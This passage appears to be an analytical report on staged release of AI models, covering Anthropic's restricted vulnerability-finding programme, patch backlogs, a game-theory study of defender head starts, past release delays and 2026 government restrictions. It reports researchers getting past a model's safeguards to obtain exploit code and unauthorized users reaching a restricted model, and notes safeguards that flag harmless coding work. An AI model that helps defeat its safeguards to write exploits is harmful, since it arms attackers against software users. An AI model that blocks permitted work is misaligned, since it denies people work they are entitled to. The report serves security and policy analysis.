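Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Finding flaws had become much easier than checking, reporting and repairing them.

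Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and many were still early in that period. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Meanwhile, business customers using an Anthropic security tool with a public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

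The backlog grew after May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's first public totals, which covered flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) updated the totals in November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
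| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, and Anthropic misses some patches. The November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found. But a patch protects people only after they install it, and the table does not include that delay.

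The programme measured this bottleneck but hardly discovered it. In April, Anthropic already hoped to publish advice on speeding up checking and patching, among other subjects. On the day of the launch, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the widely used program curl, who was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them good. A developer could have learned about the shortage of maintainers by asking several of them, but could not so easily have learned that, six weeks in, maintainers would have patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws the programme had reported.

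One use went beyond the tasks Anthropic had listed in April. At a partner bank, the model helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

### What Anthropic did with the results

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. It said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. The expansion partly addressed Schneier and Lie's complaint about a private company deciding whom to defend first, although Anthropic still chose the participants. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

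The shortage of patches did not delay a wide release. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, relying on classifiers to screen requests. Anthropic based the decision on safeguards against misuse, whether it had solved the problem that week or had become satisfied with the safeguards it already had. The release came 63 days after the restricted launch, so a maintainer who received a report on the day of the restricted launch would still have had 27 of the usual 90 days to fix the flaw.

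Restricted access also became a permanent product. In October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three levels, each giving access to its most capable models with fewer restrictions. It moved the original partners into a specialised tier.

### How much of the gain came from the model

Epoch AI's benchmarks had put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. It found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 prominent organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also given partners a great deal of money to search with, and Epoch AI thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

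Curl is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five problems there, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This suggests that the model adds little in heavily checked code, although most open-source projects get much less attention than curl. Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from that of the money by giving an older model the same code and budget.

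Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from producing fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better by severity. These improvements may matter more than they seem, because checking takes human time, which the programme lacks.

Other figures cast doubt on the severity ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's published records nearly five months into the programme. Garrity works for a company that sells information about security flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed list showed 202. Only 9.8% of the possible flaws had reached a maintainer.

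Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. He attributed this to slow reporting. The earlier patches also show that others were finding some of the same flaws, and an attacker who found one would have no reason to tell the maintainers.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch AI's uncertainty fits the evidence better than his denial. Anthropic had by then published one of the figures that Schneier and Lie had requested, reporting that 9.4% of the serious open-source findings its reviewers checked were wrong. But it had hired the firms that did most of the checking, and it gave no comparable figure for its partners' 10,000 findings.

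### The people who were not invited

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described a small group from a private online forum that gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating.

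The group apparently did no serious harm, but it had access for about two weeks before the press reported it. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could still cut off an intruder it had identified, but it could not have reversed an attack that a hostile group had already carried out. The number of invited organisations also understates how many people could misuse the access or lose control of it, since each organisation may have many employees and contractors.

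The head start depended on competitors as well as secrecy. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That left a short period of uncertain length to repair software.

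### A game of early access

Security researchers have long faced a similar problem when they find a single flaw. They usually tell the software's maker first and publish only after it has had time to fix the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines this practice, because an attacker with a capable model can find the same flaw independently, or study a patch and build an attack from it within hours. The paper therefore asks when the developer should release the model itself.

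Their answer comes from a game with three players: an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can release a new model to the defender and the attacker at once, give it to the defender some weeks earlier, or keep it from both. It chooses knowing that the other two will then play as well as they can.

The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws in weekly rounds, for up to 48 weeks. Each round, a player can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an attack, and can then strike in every remaining round. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also try to build an attack from it.

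An attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player has. When a patch ships, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes nine more weeks. A strike does one unit of damage if nobody has the patch, and proportionately less as more people install it. If c is the share of users with the patch, each strike does this much damage:

damage = 1 − c

Landolt and colleagues solve the race by working out each player's best move in the last round, then moving back one round at a time. This gives the expected damage for every possible head start. The laboratory loses 0.05 units for each week of delay and chooses the delay with the best total. For a real company, that cost would include lost sales.

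### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps shows why giving everyone a stronger model can leave the defender no better off. The table uses the average success rates estimated by Landolt and colleagues, and its last two rows give the total waiting times for a single flaw. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds and takes one week.

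| Step | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either player) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Build an attack | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |
| Average wait until the attack is ready | 39 weeks | 12 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Average wait until the patch ships | 35 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |

If the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the attack is ready about three weeks before the patch. If the defender gets early access to Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships about a week and a half before the attack is ready.

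Improving both players' models also doesn't make users install patches faster. They still take nine weeks, so an attacker who is ready sooner finds more of them unprotected. When Landolt and colleagues gave both players the same model and moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total, which combines damage with the cost of its own work, barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Holding only the attacker at Opus 4.6 improved that total to −9.47 and cut attack frequency to 0.26.

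Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's trouble to its longer list of steps, but their estimates suggest that it also matters which steps models get better at. With GPT-4o on both sides, the average patch would ship about four weeks before the attack was ready, despite the defender's extra steps. The attacker overtakes the defender only with the stronger models, which make building an attack much easier. A head start is therefore most useful for a model like Mythos Preview, whose chance of building an attack in a given week was nearly double its predecessor's, while its chance of testing a patch rose much less.

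### How long the head start should be

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice was a 24-week head start when there were two flaws to repair and a 12-week head start when there was one. Compared with immediate release to everyone, the 24-week head start saved the defender 3.48 units, while the laboratory lost 1.2 units from the delay.

Landolt and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the success rates changed the answer by drawing 150 sets of rates for each of four successive model releases, considering only a single flaw. Giving the defender early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. Support was strongest for Mythos Preview, where most of the best head starts were between nine and 15 weeks. For OpenAI's earlier move from GPT-4o to o4-mini, they ranged from eight to 36 weeks.

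Anthropic's restricted launch came nine weeks before the release of Fable 5. That is at the bottom of the range for one flaw and far below the 24 weeks for two. However, the game assumes an unrestricted release, and Fable 5's classifiers kept ordinary users from using much of its hacking ability. If those classifiers worked well, defenders kept part of their advantage after June.

### Where the game is too simple

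The game assumes full observation, so the defender always knows how far the attacker has got with each flaw. The defender can therefore work first on whichever flaw is closest to an attack, and can time each patch so that the attacker learns as little as possible from it. A real maintainer rarely knows whether anyone else has found a flaw, let alone whether an attack is nearly ready.

Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates how well the defender would do, but argue that early access would still be the best choice because the protection comes from the gap between the two models. That is plausible, since better information would also help the defender under immediate release. But they did not solve a version in which the attacker's progress is hidden, so the 24 weeks could be too long or too short.

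The assumption that the attacker stays one generation behind is more doubtful. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on hacking tests as an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI, although the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was much better at building attacks. An attacker who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards would probably have been less than a full generation behind. A 24-week head start from 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, but Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If that model came close to Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not have provided the full 24 weeks even if it had tried.

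The laboratory in the game decides alone when each player gets the model. Real laboratories have competitors, and in June 2026 the US government also influenced who could use new models. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to later work. A competing release would shorten the useful head start and might change the first laboratory's choice.

Their results also depend on how they estimated the success rates. Nobody can observe the chance that a model will write a working patch in a given week, so they asked a panel of five AI "experts" to estimate it from test results. The experts had different roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, but all ran on GPT-5.1. Five copies of one model probably share many errors, so the spread of their answers may understate the real uncertainty. The 80% to 95% support for early access would then be too high.

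The weekly cost of delay is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made the best head start neither zero nor the longest possible. A higher cost shortens the head start. The figure of 24 weeks is therefore the game's result at one assumed cost, and Anthropic could not have used it as a schedule.

The laboratory also learns nothing during the game, because it knows from the start how good the model is and only has to time the release. The game can therefore support giving defenders a head start, but not the claim that early users reveal unknown dangers. A laboratory that discovered something in week five, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during internal use, would need to change its plan, but the laboratory in the game must keep to the length it announced.

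The game's assumption about the number of flaws is the hardest to reconcile with the 2026 record. The game has one defender and at most three flaws, whereas maintainers of 680 projects had more than 4,000 reports awaiting a patch in November. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best head start in the game, but nobody can extend that pattern to thousands. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, those for writing and testing patches had the greatest effect on how often attacks succeeded, which fits the bottleneck that Anthropic reported. At the 2026 pace, a laboratory that waited for maintainers to patch most of the known flaws would wait for years while its competitors caught up. The laboratory cannot make its head start much longer, but paying people to check reports and write patches would make that time more protective.

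## What delay cost developers and users

Landolt and colleagues had to assume what each week of delay costs a laboratory. Past releases give a rougher but more realistic idea. Delay has at least four drawbacks, which affect different people.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The developer and everyone waiting | Days from the start of the stage to wide release | The date on which the developer would have opened the model without the stage |
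| Market position | The developer | Users and sales before and after a rival opens | The users and sales it would have had if it had opened first |
| Benefits that users went without | People outside the stage | Money spent or work left undone | The best tool they could use in the meantime |
| Research that outsiders could not do | Independent researchers and anyone who relies on them | Studies that needed the withheld access, and how late they appeared | Studies of models that were already open |

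How much a delay hurts developers and users depends less on its length than on what the developer would have had to do anyway and what rivals offer. A developer that spends a preview building safeguards it would have needed anyway loses less time than the full length of the preview. Users' loss depends on how good the next best tool is, so it shrinks when a rival makes a similar model available. The developer loses few sales while nobody else offers an equivalent, but many once a rival does.

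### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 behind a waitlist for 25 weeks, from 6 April to 28 September 2022. For the first 14 weeks, people without an invitation had few good alternatives. Google had announced Imagen but did not let outsiders use it, and DALL·E Mini was far weaker. Then Midjourney opened its beta to everyone in mid-July and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August, as VentureBeat pointed out on the day OpenAI dropped its waitlist.

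When OpenAI ended the waitlist for DALL·E 2, it said more than 1.5 million people were using the tool to make over two million images a day. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than three million users and four million images a day. Both figures had doubled, so the average stayed at about 1.3 images per person per day. This suggests that people on the waitlist wanted the tool about as much as existing users did. The average may slightly overstate new users' interest, because OpenAI gave each user 50 free credits in the first month and only 15 a month after that, with four images per credit. Nobody can count Stable Diffusion's users in the same way, because many ran it on their own computers.

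People in the preview also lost 15 weeks of possible income, because they could not sell their pictures until 20 July, when OpenAI granted commercial rights, including rights to images they had already made. Users had told the company that they planned to illustrate children's books and newsletters and to design characters for games. The delay spared other illustrators competition from them, so part of the loss was a transfer from one group of artists to another.

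OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist about a week after Midjourney opened, and before Stable Diffusion's release. It is unlikely to have prepared prices, commercial terms and a million invitations in a week, so Midjourney's opening probably did not prompt the expansion. By then OpenAI also had a remedy for biased images, more accurate filters and a block on uploads showing realistic faces. It had probably learned most of what it would learn from the preview by July, and it could not have kept to the old pace for long. It had admitted 1,000 people a week since May, by the dates in an archived post by OpenAI (2022), and at that rate admitting a million people would have taken 19 years.

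The last ten weeks of the waitlist are harder to defend as a time of discovery. In September OpenAI credited them with stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse, but it had already announced better filters in July and published no measurements either time. The clearest gain was the Outpainting feature. OpenAI may simply have needed time to add computing power. It did not mention competitors, but by late September people on the waitlist could make pictures with other tools. Competition probably wasn't why OpenAI began widening access, but it was a good reason to drop the waitlist.

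### Two sets of weights that escaped

A leak may end a stage of a model's release before the developer intends. Stability AI had planned to learn from hosted use of Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. The company published the weights itself that same month, so the leak probably shortened the planned study by a few weeks at most. Solaiman saw the case as a reason to build in safety measures and protection against leaks from the first stage.

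Meta had a similar experience with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023 it invited academics and other researchers to apply for the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Solaiman had described this weakness of gated downloads only weeks before.

The leak turned a limited preview into a wide release without safeguards. Within two weeks, programmers had the smallest model running on laptops. A Stanford team showed in March that anyone with that model could train it to follow instructions for less than $600. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse before sharing the model.

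The leak sped up research by letting people whom Meta had not approved study the inner workings of a strong language model, which OpenAI's customers could not do with GPT-3. But it gave an advantage to people who ignored the rules, while more careful researchers were still waiting for answers to their applications. Four months later, Meta stopped limiting access to approved researchers and published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

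Neither company had the several weeks that Solaiman considers the minimum for substantial research on a model's social effects. Once hundreds of people have a copy of the weights, a developer should expect the stage to last only days. Studies that need longer have to be done on the developer's own servers before it shares the weights with anyone.

### The models that Google and Anthropic held back

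Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. It first let the public try the model in August 2022, when it opened a few narrow demonstrations to small groups. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left by then and founded a rival chatbot company, Character.AI. In May 2022 Google also announced an image generator, Imagen, without releasing its code or a public demonstration, citing the risks of misuse and bias.

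Keeping a system fully closed harms outside researchers the most. Solaiman found that Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for more fully closed systems than anyone else. Outsiders see only the samples that the developer picks. Some developers have shown only animals or human silhouettes, so nobody else could check how their models drew people. The hosted preview of DALL·E 2, though limited, let Marcus and others publish the model's faults within weeks. API access let researchers go further and work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was selling.

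Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said in March 2023 that it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress by demonstrating the most advanced abilities. It released Claude that month, once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

The gap had narrowed because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million users in two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and began admitting people from a waitlist on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Some of the harm to Google came from rushing to catch up after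 its earlier caution.

Caution lost Google and Anthropic the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, but the order of the companies in late 2026 does not match how cautious they were in 2022. Anthropic had been as cautious as Google, yet the Associated Press called it OpenAI's chief rival in June 2026. In October, Google was trying to regain ground against both after months of delays and a leadership shake-up at its DeepMind lab, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Those recent troubles explain Google's position that month better than a decision about LaMDA several years earlier, though many people concluded that caution had lost it the lead.

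Anthropic's rise shows that a developer can hold back a model for several months without losing for good. But Anthropic might be even larger if it had launched Claude first in 2022, and its rise doesn't show how many sales it missed along the way. Google's survival is weak evidence about how a small company would fare, because Google had far more money and staff with which to recover.

The benefits of the two companies' restraint are also hard to see. If Anthropic hoped to delay a race, the delay lasted until November, when a competitor that did not share its policy opened a chatbot to everyone. Keeping LaMDA inside Google for 18 months did not prepare the public for chatbots either, since hardly anyone outside the company had talked to it.

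### The restrictions of 2026

In 2022 each company decided for itself how long to wait. In June 2026 the US government made that decision for two of them, and Google restricted one of its own models that autumn.

| Model | Restriction began | Wide access | Length | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | 12 June, three days after wide release | 1 July | 19 days | Nobody outside Anthropic |
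| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | 12 June | None planned | 14 days for the first group to regain it | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June, then some US organisations |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | About 20 partners approved by the government |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Trusted cyber defenders first |

Officials gave more than one reason for acting against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with reported weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic complained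 that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to point out several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

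Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, agreed with it. He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no danger that other public models did not also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). If he was right, the suspension withheld an ability that attackers could get elsewhere. This does not fully answer Lutnick, who was worried about which governments might obtain the models as well as about one way to bypass their filters. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a claim too vague to check.

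The 19-day interruption to Fable 5 harmed users less than it might have, because they could still use Anthropic's older models and competitors' models. But it was worse for them than a late release would have been, since they had already begun working with the model. Users were still affected after 1 July. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one had.

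A short preview might have avoided most of this. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, but a report from Amazon, already a partner in Project Glasswing, set off the order. If Anthropic had given its partners the public version of Fable 5 with its safeguards for two weeks, it could have received the report and retrained the classifier before anybody depended on the model. The company has since promised government evaluators early access to both models and safeguards.

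It is also drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale rates how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound. An agreed scale would let officials match the length of a restriction to the danger, which nobody could do in June.

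### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 and for Gemini

The government had a clearer procedure for GPT-5.6, but no more legal basis. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that let agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if the companies volunteered. For GPT-5.6, officials went further and approved the customers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model because of its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

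OpenAI accepted the preview only as a short-term step, and Sam Altman told employees that the company did not think an access list drawn up by the government was sustainable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint would apply even if every decision had been correct, because excluded customers had no rule to appeal to.

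OpenAI's prices allow a rough estimate of what the wait cost ordinary customers. OpenAI said that Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 for work Terra could do would have saved $5,000 a day, or $65,000 over the 13 days. Few companies switch models on the first day, so the typical loss was smaller. The delay also kept most security teams from using Sol, the strongest model, which roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. Most of those teams had no access to Mythos Preview either.

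The benefit of those 13 days is harder to estimate. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, but the public does not know what the concerns were. If OpenAI had published how often its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, outsiders could have better judged whether the preview was worth the delay.

Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon was equally short. The company at first planned to release the model only to a limited group (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It started with trusted cyber defenders and planned to continue with paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but gave no date (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026). On 13 October, it announced access for developers, businesses, scientists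 and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In the Gemini app, access was for people on the paid Pro and Ultra plans (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, 2026).

Argon was already months late for other reasons, and its restricted stage added only 13 days. That gave defenders little time compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, or the longer head starts that Landolt and colleagues favoured. A developer loses little by restricting a model for 13 days, but it also gains little unless it learns something in that time that changes the release.

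### When several leaders restrict at once

From 26 June to 1 July, the public could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's. By the end of September, all three leading US companies had restricted access to their models' hacking abilities. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions of its coming model, Astra (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The next day, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Google's limited programme for governments and trusted partners.

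A company loses few customers by holding a model back if its competitors are doing the same. In the two weeks when only Anthropic was under orders, its customers could move to a competitor's latest model. During the five days when both companies' restrictions overlapped, neither could attract the other's customers with a newer model.

Users lose more when every developer restricts its newest model than when only one does. Suppose a security team's work is worth 100 units a week with the newest model, 90 with a rival's equivalent and 60 with last year's. If one developer restricts its model, the team can switch to the rival's and lose 10 units a week. If all of them do, it has to use last year's and loses 40. Attackers can also switch to a competitor when one company restricts a dangerous ability, but have to use older tools when every company does, so a joint restriction improves security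 more. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the lost value would have gone to attackers, which is probably a lot for tools that write working exploits and very little for a model that mostly drafts emails.

This is a reason to withhold particular functions rather than whole models. OpenAI planned to give everyone Astra's general abilities and restrict only the cyber functions, so most people would lose nothing they wanted. Defenders outside the chosen group would still lose out, and OpenAI admitted that the limits would block some legitimate security work. It also warned that its safeguards might mistake ordinary work for misuse, even in long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent could review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

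A joint restriction binds only the companies that take part. Stamos thought the order against Fable would help China and called it the "dumbest thing" officials could do if they wanted to win. His point is stronger when several American companies hold back together, because customers then have more reason to look abroad. By August, they could turn to open Chinese models such as GLM-5.3.

The government's decisions in June also affected companies and their customers unevenly. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, five days before the public got back the more heavily guarded Fable 5. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer, and on 9 July Mythos 5 was still open only to a narrow set of American organisations. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. A common waiting period would remove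 most of the competitive disadvantage among American companies, but users could still wait longer. If the executive order's 30 days had been a fixed wait for everyone, counted from the day each restriction began, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon would each have reached the public 17 days later than they did.
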